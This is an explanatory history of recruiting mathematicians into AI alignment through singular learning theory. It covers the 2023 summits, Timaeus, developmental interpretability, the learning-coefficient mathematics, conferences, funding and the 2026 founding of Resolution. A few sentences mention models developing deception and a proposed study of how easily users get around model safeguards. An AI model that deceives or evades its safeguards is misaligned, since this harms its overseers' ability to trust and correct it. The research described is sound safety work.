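# Recruiting mathematicians into AI alignment: the singular learning theory summits and Timaeus

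## Choosing a subject mathematicians can work on: singular learning theory

In 2023 four people set out to bring mathematicians and physicists into AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They chose to do this through singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry. They ran a summit on SLT in Berkeley in June and July 2023 and a conference in Oxford that November, recorded the lectures and published a list of open problems. In October 2023 they announced a nonprofit, Timaeus, to continue the work. In June 2026 its leaders and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, founded a larger nonprofit, Resolution.

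Daniel Murfet, the senior scientist of the four, worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic at the University of Melbourne. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. According to Timaeus's launch announcement, Hoogland had co-founded a health-technology company before turning to AI safety, and van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics.

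### How Murfet came to alignment

Murfet was the first mathematician the effort won over. He told Daniel Filan in a 2024 podcast episode, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that he had followed deep learning as a spectator since the early 2010s. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws (the regular improvement of networks as their size and training data increase) persuaded him that there was real science in it. Looking for a way into the field using the mathematics he already knew, he opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. He decided that its thesis could not possibly be true and put the book away, but later came back to it.

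Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to ask what SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email, and when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, he replied that he did not think SLT was useful for it. Murfet was already convinced that AI would keep improving, and he changed his mind as he read more about the alignment problem and talked with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student. He also found it hard to continue with long-term mathematics if machines might soon do the same work for a few cents.

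The ideas developed on metauni, an online learning community founded by Murfet that hosted hundreds of seminars, some on AI alignment. His "SLT for Alignment Plan" came out of these seminars and sketched how SLT might connect with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel presented SLT to alignment researchers in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

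The order of events matters to anyone who wants to copy the approach. Murfet took up SLT for its own sake and came to care about alignment only later, for reasons that had little to do with geometry. The mathematics then gave him something useful to do in alignment and made it easier to move into the field.

### What singular learning theory says

A neural network has many adjustable parameters, and its loss landscape is its training error plotted over all their possible settings. Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over these settings and updates it as data arrive. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Statisticians compare regions of the landscape by their free energy, F. The posterior gives each region a probability proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest F is the most probable.

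For a classical model such as linear regression, n examples pin down each of the d parameters to within about 1/√n. The settings still in play fill a volume of about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is the classical penalty for complexity:

F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

Here log is the natural logarithm, and L is the lowest average loss per example in the region, where loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the observed data. The formula assumes that different settings give different models and that every small change of setting changes the model's predictions.

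Neural networks break both. In a network with the common ReLU activation, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the output. More data will never narrow the posterior along such a direction, so d/2 includes a penalty for parameters that make no difference. Subtracting a fixed amount would correct for this if every region had the same amount of slack. But Murfet explained to Filan that different kinds of solution have different kinds of slack, and the theory is about how they trade off against one another.

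Suppose a very small network outputs a·tanh(bx), where a and b are its two parameters, and the right answer is always zero. The network is then perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these settings form a cross when a is plotted against b. From the centre of the cross, changing either parameter alone keeps the output at zero, but changing both does not. The centre is a singularity, and the bell-shaped posterior of classical statistics does not fit around it.

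Watanabe's free energy formula covers these cases. To leading order,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where λ, the learning coefficient, replaces d/2. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*, a short account for mathematicians, calls it a measure of effective dimension. A more pictorial version appears in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*: λ measures how fast the volume of acceptable settings shrinks as one lowers the permitted loss. If one permits an excess loss of ε above the minimum, that volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With n examples the data can distinguish losses down to about 1/n, so a volume of about n^(−λ) survives, and minus its logarithm is λ log n.

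When the loss near its minimum is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. Murfet's example has ten parameters but only eight squares, so λ is 4, while the classical formula gives 5. A lower λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that more of its neighbourhood behaves the same way.

Computing λ near a singularity takes algebraic geometry, because the loss there is not a sum of squares. Resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, guarantees changes of coordinates that turn the excess loss into a product of powers of the new coordinates, times a factor that is never zero. Suppose a coordinate u appears in that product as u^(2k), and the change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor of u^h. Then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) among the coordinates that appear.

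The excess loss of the small network is close to a²b² (up to a constant), which already has the required form. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so λ = 1/2, whereas the classical formula gives d/2 = 1. An ordinary bowl, a² + b², needs one substitution to reach the required form. Setting b = ac turns it into a²(1 + c²) with a volume factor of |a|, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 1, which matches the classical formula.

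This kind of calculation is far from feasible for large networks. Murfet said in 2024 that theorists still did not understand deeper nonlinear networks in SLT. His group therefore estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC), the value of λ near a particular setting, by sampling the settings around it.

### A worked phase transition

Suppose a landscape has two good regions. Region A holds a simple solution with λ = 5, and region B holds a more complicated one with λ = 15 but a loss lower by 0.02. A has an extra penalty of 0.02n for its errors and B has an extra penalty of 10 log n for its complexity, so B is favored once 0.02n exceeds 10 log n.

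| Examples (n) | A's extra cost, 0.02n | B's extra cost, 10 log n | What the posterior prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 69.1 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 4,000 | 80.0 | 82.9 | A, by about 19 to 1 |
| 4,300 | 86.0 | 83.7 | B, by about 10 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 200.0 | 92.1 | B, overwhelmingly |

The two values cross at about n = 4,170. Within a few hundred examples, the posterior shifts from one kind of solution to another, which SLT researchers call a phase transition. A classical posterior only concentrates more closely around one answer as n grows.

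The formula omits smaller terms, including a log log n term and a constant. Murfet warned that the constant can matter at the sample sizes his group uses in experiments. In the example above, adding a constant of 3 to B's side would delay the switch by about 170 examples.

There is a larger gap between the posterior and how engineers train networks. Training adjusts a single setting of the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, while the theory describes how a probability distribution over settings changes as data accumulate. Murfet told Filan that the step from one to the other had no rigorous justification and had to be tested by experiment. Under *Announcing Timaeus*, the launch post on LessWrong, a commenter asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks larger than toy models. The reply distinguished Bayesian phase transitions from the "dynamical" kind seen during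 training. It acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy models, but said that reasonable confidence in them was justified.

Timaeus (2024) reported transitions in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The transitions were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, and Timaeus began calling them "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology. The same update linked to a criticism of SLT by the researcher Joar Skalse.

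### What it was supposed to do for alignment

The research programme that came out of the Berkeley summit, developmental interpretability, tries to understand a network by studying how its structure forms during training, much as embryology explains an organism by the steps that build it. Hoogland gave the practical reason in *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. A model may have hundreds of billions of parameters, and if far fewer changes produced it, those changes are easier to understand. Single training steps are too numerous and too small to be the unit of study, so the founders proposed phase transitions.

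For alignment, the modest hope was a warning system that would show evaluators when in training, and where in the network, something new had formed. The ambitious hope was that developers could intervene or stop the training run before the model developed a dangerous ability or a habit of deception.

Most alignment methods work by adjusting the training data. Murfet suspects that patterns put into a model this way may sit less deeply than the patterns behind its general abilities, and may break first in unfamiliar conditions. He also hoped that geometry could measure how deep a model's structures are, which would let researchers test this suspicion. He told Filan that this was a motivating story without much support yet.

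This approach depends on enough of the important structure forming in transitions that researchers can detect. When Timaeus launched, it called doubt about this the strongest critique it knew of. Nobody knew how common the transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment, and Timaeus made finding out one of its first priorities.

### The case for recruiting established scientists

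Timaeus's founders argued that alignment had too few senior researchers and mentors. The young people already in the field would grow into those roles, but the founders thought the problem was too large and urgent to wait for them. Universities already had experienced scientists, but those scientists lacked a place to start in alignment. The founders thought SLT could provide one, because a geometer or a physicist could begin on a concrete project in familiar language.

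*Singularities against the Singularity*, the 2023 announcement of the Berkeley summit, pointed out that in solid-state physics the geometry of an energy landscape determines how a material behaves, and that SLT treats the loss landscape in much the same way.

SLT was less accessible to mathematicians than the argument suggests, and most of the intended recruits needed insiders to prepare the subject before they could take it up. They knew algebraic geometry, but hardly any of them knew SLT. When Murfet took it up, the people working on it were Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. In 2024, a year after the summit, Murfet could name only three people with a strong background in geometry who were working on SLT, including himself, and he said that many more people were coming from machine learning. He attributed part of the difficulty to resolution of singularities,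 from which it is hard to get intuition. Two of the three, Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Murfet's doctoral student Zhongtian Chen, were working on another approach that used objects called jet schemes, and Murfet thought a good starting point for outside geometers was still a few months away.

### Could it speed up AI instead?

The founders themselves raised the concerns that a better theory of how networks learn might help people build more powerful ones, and that scientists drawn in by alignment might end up contributing to that. Timaeus accepted that progress on the theory could accelerate AI capabilities in the medium term. It said it was taking advice and promised to have "institutional forms" in place to deal with the risk by the end of the research sprint then under way. On the second concern, it replied that scientists were already starting to think about AI risk as it became more visible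 and would enter the field anyway, so the open questions were when they would start and what they would work on.

The second reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a scientist who arrives through SLT will keep working on safety, and the announcement gives no evidence for that.

Murfet's answer to Filan was more tentative. He argued that capabilities have advanced with essentially no theory, while alignment may need it. A little more theory does little extra harm if AI can reach dangerous levels without any deep new insight. But if progress stalls for lack of one, that insight might come from SLT, and he said the group would then have to reconsider. He admitted that he had no systematic way of weighing these two possibilities, and that his answer might look foolish within six months.

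The founders had also made a more specific promise when they sought money in 2023 for a six-month trial of developmental interpretability. They listed a confidential assessment of its capability risks among the goals and included a fellowship for that purpose. They thought the risk was quite low for the first year and were less sure about later. Timaeus reported no outcome in its February 2024 update. Timaeus (2025), its review of the following year, does not mention the assessment, and neither does the note Hoogland wrote to close a follow-up grant in August 2026, on the page of Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. The assessment may have been carried out anyway, since it was meant to be confidential, but outsiders cannot learn from it.

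In the comments under *Announcing Timaeus* in 2023, Timaeus said that its publishing policy was "not publish-by-default" and that it decided project by project. By the follow-up proposal in 2024, it aimed by default to publish in the major conferences and journals, with case-by-case exceptions for capability risk. Resolution said at its founding in 2026 that it would publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a dual-use review, which checks for results that could be used for harm as well as good.

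## Holding the meetings and recording the lectures

The Berkeley summit opened on 19 June 2023, before Timaeus existed. According to *Announcing Timaeus*, the founders began planning Timaeus that month. The summit's organisers wanted to teach SLT to alignment researchers, start new collaborations and build tools. Bringing established scientists into alignment became a declared aim when Timaeus launched in October.

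### Two weeks in Berkeley

The first week was a course called the Primer. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research centre in Berkeley, streamed it live. Lin (2023) invited anyone to register for free in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*. The organisers aimed it at people with the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in a technical subject.

The lectures covered SLT, algebraic geometry, thermodynamics (the source of the idea of free energy) and catastrophe theory (the study of how a smooth change in conditions can make a system jump from one stable state to another). Other sessions covered experiments and introduced alignment and mechanistic interpretability, so a physicist and an alignment researcher could each start the second week with some of the other's background.

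In the second week, a smaller group met in person to apply this material to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The paper studies it in networks small enough to inspect completely, which are trained to compress a list of features into a few numbers and then reconstruct the list. The programme also had research talks, open discussion and a weekend hackathon for building tools based on SLT.

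Training can move such a network from one plateau of the loss to a lower one, and the organisers wanted to know whether a Bayesian phase transition explained the drop. A reply under *Announcing Timaeus* later described a test that follows from the free energy formula. A Bayesian transition can exist only if the plateau with the lower loss also has the higher LLC. Researchers can check this by estimating the LLC at both plateaus, even in networks where they cannot prove anything.

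The organisers presented early results on the toy models in one of the summit's lectures. The full analysis appeared in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), by Zhongtian Chen and four co-authors. According to Timaeus, four of the five worked at the University of Melbourne, where Murfet had his research group. The paper shows that the organisers had picked a problem a small team could finish, but it is weak evidence that the residential week drew new people into research.

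In July 2023 the organisers applied for funding on Manifund, a website where donors support projects directly. They wrote that roughly 140 people had taken part online and 40 in person. They did not say how many were mathematicians or physicists.

### From the summit to a research agenda

Watanabe gave the keynote address. He described learning in modern machines as a process dominated by phase transitions. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues built their case for the new programme on that point in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023). They published it on 12 July, ten days after the summit was due to end, and presented it as an outline of the key ideas to mark the summit's completion.

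The ideas predated the summit, going back to Murfet's "SLT for Alignment Plan". Two days before the opening, Lin wrote that the Primer would include the outline of a research agenda. The summit gave the organisers an audience for the plan and a reason to write it up. Daniel Filan, who read an early draft, had also attended the lectures. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), he said he had found them "pretty fun" even without going to "the fun bit".

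Hoogland and colleagues gave three reasons for studying phase transitions. Researchers had already found examples during training, existing measures such as the learning coefficient could help to detect them, and the same kinds of transition might recur across different networks. Besides the doubt that enough structure forms in transitions, which Timaeus repeated at its launch, they listed three other ways in which the programme could fail:

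- Transitions happen so constantly that nobody can sort the important ones from the rest.
- Each transition involves most of the network, so researchers have to interpret the whole model again every time.
- The structures form in transitions but do not fit together into an account of the finished model.

The first task of the six-month trial was to complete the analysis of the toy models from the summit's second week, so a participant could go straight from the summit's shared problem to the research plan. The next task was to do the same for induction heads, components of a language model that help it continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

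### The lectures and notes

The organisers recorded the lectures, but their figures for the total differ. Hoogland and colleagues wrote of over 20 hours on the necessary background, while the proposal on Manifund gives a total of over 30 hours. The smaller figure may leave out the research talks.

The lectures on the theory came in two series, "SLT High" and "SLT Low". The third SLT High lecture covers the learning coefficient, and the fourth covers the toy models. There were also physics lectures. A video index headed *singular learning theory* lists the third, on singularities and nonlinear dynamics, at 80 minutes. Watanabe's keynote lasts just under half an hour, and a talk called "The Plan" lasts about 22 minutes.

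The organisers also promised about 200 pages of lecture notes. When Timaeus listed its outputs in February 2024, including several from before its launch, it mentioned a list of learning materials but no lecture notes, so the notes may never have come out in the promised form.

The Primer did have a written companion. Liam Carroll had written his master's thesis under Murfet's supervision, and he turned it into a series of posts with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI. In the first post, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll (2023) told readers that they needed only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, and no algebraic geometry. The five posts appeared between 15 and 24 June, according to the dates in Timaeus' *Latest News*, so most were available by the end of the Primer.

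Alignment researchers also challenged the theory in comments on the posts. One was puzzled by the amount of mathematics and thought it would be enough to count how many settings of a network produce each function. Another objected that Carroll had been unfair to classical theory, because VC theory, a standard part of it, already measures a class of models by the behaviours it can produce rather than simply counting parameters.

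Timaeus's progress updates don't include viewing figures for the lectures. At some point the link to the recordings stopped working, and a reader of Carroll's post asked where they had gone. Someone replied that the playlist had "splintered" and gave a new link. A team that records its lectures for later recruits needs someone to maintain the recordings after the meeting.

### Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford

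Three more meetings followed within five months, each with a local partner or host.

| Meeting | Dates in 2023 | Length | Partner or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam workshop | 18–21 September | 4 days | Collaborators at the University of Amsterdam |
| Melbourne hackathon | Early October | 2 days | AI Safety Melbourne and Responsible AI Development |
| Oxford conference | 5–12 November | 7 days | Wytham Abbey |

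The Amsterdam workshop followed the Berkeley design on a smaller scale. The organisers expected a mixed audience, so the first day provided background from machine learning, statistics and singularity theory. The remaining days centred on a single paper, then about a month old, on estimating the LLC. According to the workshop's page, *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*, the workshop would cover both the theory and the practice of the method, but would have time only to touch on developmental interpretability.

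In Melbourne the participants worked on short projects, and they could show unfinished work at a demo day in November. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob used the hackathon to study a network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Networks trained on this task can memorise the examples first and find the general rule much later. Hoogland told Filan that the learning coefficient correlated very cleanly with the size of the task the network was memorising. The reply under *Announcing Timaeus* cited their post as evidence for a Bayesian phase transition.

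In *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) asked people to prepare for Oxford, recommending Carroll's posts and suggesting several of the Berkeley lectures. The conference would review the basics before turning to the latest results, and newcomers did not need to have attended the summit. The organisers said plainly that they considered superintelligent AI a serious risk to humanity, but invited people who doubted this to come and contribute "on their own terms". This was a sensible way to recruit academics, given Murfet's own route into the field.

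Attendance was free, and Wytham Abbey provided lodging, food and transport from Oxford. Participants paid their own way to the city, but they could ask for help. After all the places filled, the organisers offered some of the talks online and said that people already in the area might be able to visit for the day.

Timaeus reported that academics came from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and its February 2024 update linked to the talks. Some of these academics may not have been new recruits, since *Announcing Timaeus* had named collaborators at universities in Madrid, Amsterdam and Melbourne two weeks before the conference.

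After the conference, senior researchers stayed for two more days, during which Timaeus introduced them to long-term open problems in one part of its agenda.

### Choosing between the formats

The online course at Berkeley reached more than three times as many people as the residential week, and its recordings could also prepare people for Oxford. The course is the easiest part to copy. However, the organisers did not report how many of the 140 people finished it, and people can watch lectures without committing to anything.

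A residential meeting requires more from its participants and funders. Timaeus did not give the cost of any meeting in its progress updates. The Oxford meeting depended on a host willing to house and feed everyone for a week, and a team without such a host would have to find other funding for room and board.

The Berkeley and Amsterdam meetings both began with lectures on the background and then turned to one paper. This order makes sense when geometers and machine learning researchers arrive with different vocabularies. After lectures alone, a geometer could understand the theory well but not know what to do next. A shared problem may suit the organisers better than the guests, however, and Murfet's group was already working on the one used at Berkeley.

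Students and senior academics also needed different things. A student could try out the subject in a two-day hackathon and finish with a result. An established scientist who might bring a whole research group along presumably needs a problem that will last for years, and the extra days at Oxford offered that. In February 2024 Timaeus still described itself as "bottlenecked on senior researchers" who could set directions and lead projects. The programme had not solved this shortage by then, but it may have had later effects, since three months is a short time for a professor to change fields.

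### Wider meetings: ILIAD and ODYSSEY

The next large meeting went beyond SLT. In *Announcing ILIAD*, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) invited more than 100 researchers to a conference on the mathematics of alignment at Lighthaven in Berkeley, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. Tickets were free, and the venue had shared rooms for about 60% of the participants.

ILIAD announced five tracks. Hoogland led the one on SLT, and Paul Riechers led one on computational mechanics, which describes complex systems by how they store and process information. The track on agent foundations used decision theory, logic and game theory to study what it means to reason, believe and want. Tom Everitt's track used causal models to study agents' incentives, and John Wentworth's covered how the approaches fit together. Participants could also propose and lead their own sessions, a format known as an unconference.

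The organisers explained the wider scope only briefly, calling the theme "ecumenical" and the goal "finding the True Names of AI alignment". Alignment researchers use "True Names" to mean exact mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency that hold up under pressure. Hoogland told Filan that ILIAD was part of Timaeus's outreach and brought together several theoretical approaches to AI safety.

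There are practical reasons for such a change. SLT suits people who know geometry or statistical physics, while a logician or a game theorist can enter alignment more easily through agent foundations. Researchers in each area may also need one another's work. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the speakers ILIAD announced, later reviewed the agenda that Hoogland and colleagues had published after Berkeley. Kosoy thought it could link theoretical and empirical work on alignment, but that SLT still had to connect Bayesian learning to ordinary training, a gap Murfet also acknowledged, and explain what makes neural networks special among singular models. Theorists from outside SLT might help with both problems.

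The wider format would have given less help to a mathematician who arrived knowing nothing about SLT. According to its announcement, ILIAD would have organised sessions for anyone nervous about directing their own time, but it did not offer a week-long course like the Primer. Timaeus continued to teach the subject elsewhere, and lists several talks in an SLT seminar during 2025.

The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place at Lighthaven on 25–29 August 2025 and again drew more than 100 people. Its organisers added topics such as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. ILIAD (2025) also planned a volume of peer-reviewed proceedings and offered featured talks to people whose papers had been provisionally accepted. This gave academics a more familiar reason to attend, since a reviewed paper usually counts more towards a university career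 than a hackathon project. The conference website, which Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* preserves, links to the submissions. ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 participants at the third conference, AENEID, in August 2026.

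## Turning attendees into researchers

A mathematician who had watched the Berkeley lectures still needed a problem to work on and people to ask about it. The organisers published a list of open problems on devinterp.com, the research programme's website, and ran a Discord chat server with a channel for the problems. Timaeus worked mainly online, so its staff used the same server. It also scheduled virtual demo days for November 2023, where independent and junior researchers could present their work.

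### The open problems

One project on the list, "Task Variability", was to measure how a network's LLC changes with the difficulty of its task. *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models* (2023) reports one attempt. The author made nine tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In the easiest task the network only had to tell 0 from 1, and each later task added another digit. The author trained two kinds of network, each with about 120,000 parameters, on every task and estimated their LLCs.

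The LLC rose roughly linearly with the number of digits. It was usually lower for the convolutional network, whose design suits images, than for the fully connected one. This fits the intuition that the convolutional design builds in some of the complexity that the other network has to learn. A reader asked why the two networks' LLCs diverged only after five digits. The author repeated the experiment ten times with the digits in different orders and still could not explain it. One person could finish a project of this size, and it led to a new question.

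Hoogland and van Wingerden described harder problems in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023), the post introducing their software package, devinterp. Experimenters needed to check LLC estimates against networks whose exact LLC theorists can calculate, and theorists needed to extend the learning coefficient to parameter settings that are not at a minimum of the loss. In a footnote, they noted that nobody had yet extended the minimum description length principle (which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to specify) to singular models.

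Researchers have since made progress on two of these problems. By February 2024, Timaeus had reported accurate estimates in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks leave out the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. Urdshals and colleagues extended the minimum description length principle to singular models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funded that work, according to Timaeus's closing note on its 2024 grant.

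### The software package

The devinterp package estimates the LLC of a trained network by letting its weights wander. Each step moves the weights slightly towards lower loss, adds random noise and pulls them back towards their starting point. The less the loss rises, the lower the estimate. With n training examples,

LLC ≈ n × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start) / log n

The formula requires sampling from a suitably flattened version of the posterior. With 60,000 examples, log n is about 11, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an LLC of about 55.

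A newcomer could install the package with one command and start from example notebooks, which contain code to run and change. Getting a reliable estimate was harder. The user has to choose the step size and the strength of the pull, and the estimate comes out negative if the weights move to a place with lower loss than the start. Hoogland and van Wingerden warned readers about this, and the MNIST experiment also gave negative or very high values when the noise and the pull were badly adjusted.

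### The MATS stream and the Melbourne course

Timaeus also mentored a stream in MATS, a programme in which experienced alignment researchers train new ones. According to MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, applicants spent ten hours investigating a small open problem, which they chose from a list or proposed themselves, and wrote up their progress. They had to stay under 16 hours to keep the selection fair, and they could copy code from existing notebooks. Timaeus did not expect them to solve the problem or to know the field already.

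The people it accepted would meet Murfet weekly as a group and talk to Hoogland more often, one-on-one. They did this remotely, through the Discord server.

The programme was meant to attract mathematicians, and the stream described algebraic geometry and statistical physics as a natural background. But at this stage the stream gave priority to applicants with more software development experience who could quickly get machine learning experiments running on their own. This was reasonable, because Hoogland and van Wingerden had written that engineering was holding back the LLC estimates more than theory was.

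A university course might have suited mathematicians better. Timaeus planned to pilot one called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, modelled on the graduate mathematical methods courses that physicists take. Timaeus does not mention the course in its review of 2024, so it may never have run. In November and December 2025, the University of Sydney hosted a six-week programme on the mathematics of AI safety. Its organisers wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked a clear entry point, the problem Timaeus's founders had set out to solve in 2023.

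### How many participants became researchers?

In October 2023 Timaeus named 13 people with whom it was actively collaborating.

| Group | Collaborators | Earlier connection to Murfet | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne | Susan Wei, Edmund Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock, Will Troiani | Worked or studied at the same university | Several wrote further papers on SLT |
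| Academics elsewhere | Calin Lazaroiu, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Tom Burns | None recorded | Pepin Lehalleur led a 2025 position paper |
| Independent or alignment researchers | Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Liam Carroll, Jake Mendel, Zach Furman | Farrugia-Roberts and Carroll were former master's students | By mid-2024 three had posts at Timaeus and Mendel was at Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation |

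The summit had about 180 participants if the online and in-person groups did not overlap. The thirteen would be about 7% of that total, but eight of them had a connection to Murfet or the University of Melbourne, and the other five would be less than 3%. Some of those five may also have known Murfet already, since he had published in Lazaroiu's field, mathematical physics, and in Pepin Lehalleur's, algebraic geometry.

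Neither percentage measures the summit's success at recruiting researchers. Timaeus did not say which of the thirteen had attended, and its list leaves out anyone who took up SLT alone, joined later or moved to another part of alignment. No one knows what these people would have done without the summit. In Farrugia-Roberts's case, the influence also ran the other way, since conversations with him had helped bring Murfet into alignment.

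Of the three outside academics, Pepin Lehalleur clearly continued to work on SLT. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* set out Timaeus's view of how training data shapes a model's structure. Timaeus's review of 2024 mentions neither Lazaroiu nor Burns, although they may have continued to work on SLT elsewhere.

Furman came closest to following the intended route. In October 2023 Furman was an independent researcher on the list of collaborators. By February 2024 Furman was a research assistant at Timaeus and had written a paper with Lau on the accuracy of LLC estimates. It is not clear whether the summit, the open problems or something else led Furman into this work.

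A team that repeats the exercise could learn much more by asking participants about their current work when they register, and again a year later.

### Staff and money at Timaeus

Timaeus grew steadily, though it was short of money for much of its first year.

| Date | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 | First grant of $142,000 |
| February 2024 | 6 | Enough to last until October |
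| Mid-2024 | 6.5 full-time equivalents | $800,000 raised since October 2023 |
| February 2025 | 8, soon to be up to 12 | About $2.5 million for 2025 |

The founders already had a shortlist of outside researchers to hire when they applied for the first grant on Manifund in July 2023. One of the main donors, Evan Hubinger, had supervised Hoogland in MATS and advised Timaeus. Mathematicians who start a similar project without such connections may find a first grant harder to get.

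In February 2024 Timaeus said it was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety and would lose excellent researchers if this continued. Later that year it asked for $670,000 on Manifund, including $355,000 for researchers and $55,000 for computing. It received $80,680 and covered the rest of its costs from other sources, including UK AISI. In early 2025 Timaeus offered salaries between $70,000 and $140,000 for roles including research lead.

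Timaeus's clearest gain in senior researchers was Murfet, a member of the founding group who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to become director of research at Timaeus. Timaeus listed Murfet in that role in January 2026.

### Use of the methods elsewhere

Some people applied the methods without joining Timaeus. *Developmental Stages in Multi-Problem Grokking* (2024) was a final project for an online alignment course run by BlueDot Impact. It trained a small transformer on modular addition and modular multiplication at once, and used LLC estimates to look for stages in the training.

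LOGML, a summer school on geometry and machine learning, has offered at least two projects involving the LLC. Li, a postdoctoral fellow at the Max Planck Institute who works on algebraic geometry and the theory of machine learning, led *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks*. *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment* came from Estan Ruiz, a doctoral student at Imperial College London who had moved from pure mathematics to machine learning. Estan Ruiz suggested training language models with different safety techniques and testing whether changes in the LLC are related to how easily users can get around the models' safeguards.

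Li and Estan Ruiz are the kind of people the founders hoped to reach. Estan Ruiz's project draws on papers by Hoogland and other Timaeus researchers, so the subject may have spread as much through publications as through meetings.

Larger organisations took an interest too. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, an informal adviser to Timaeus, gave it some credit in 2024 for popularising the study of networks throughout training. Gleave cited the interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open research group, which had started similar work. UK AISI included the LLC in its research questions on learning theory, as one measurement that might distinguish the kinds of solution a network can reach. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in this area. Even the low estimate is larger than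 Timaeus's staff in early 2025.

### The founding of Resolution

Resolution, at first called Sequent, named seven founders when it launched in June 2026. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from UK AISI, where Irving was chief scientist and the other two were on the alignment team. Gietelink Oldenziel, the fourth founder of Timaeus, was not among the seven.

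Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It soon announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The base alone is more than 40 times Timaeus's funding for 2025, although Resolution did not say in the announcement how many years the base covers. Resolution also promised pay well above the norms for nonprofits and universities.

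The founders gave several reasons for building something so large. They judged that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, including Timaeus, had yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. They also thought the different theories needed to be combined. SLT might show when in training to intervene, but it could not specify what behaviour to aim for, and research on scalable oversight might fill that gap. Separate organisations that exchanged ideas only every six months would have very few chances to combine their work if superintelligence arrived within a few years.

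Size has practical advantages as well. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outside groups that lack good security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Resolution also wanted to spend heavily on running AI models as researchers, which it thought would account for most of its impact. It planned to let a handful of research directors choose their own topics and staff, to keep some of the independence of small teams.

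Resolution is a different kind of organisation from the one that taught the Primer. It said it would hire experienced researchers and did not currently plan to recruit or develop people who needed substantial mentoring. It acknowledged that this might reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and that competing with other new organisations for experienced people might worsen the shortage of them. It hoped that other groups would do the training, and its grant includes a small budget for funding work elsewhere. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines", whereas UK AISI's alignment team had bet on building up the field.

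### Recruiting mathematicians when AI can prove theorems

By the time Murfet co-founded Resolution, his old worry about machines taking over mathematics also applied to the mathematics used in alignment. In May 2026 an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about points in the plane. Resolution cited this result and the rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 as signs that automated alignment research might now be possible.

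Irving argued that AI could speed up theory more than experimental work, because researchers can train a model on tasks where a proof is either correct or not. Mathematicians' ability to supply proofs, which was part of their appeal in 2023, is therefore less valuable to alignment.

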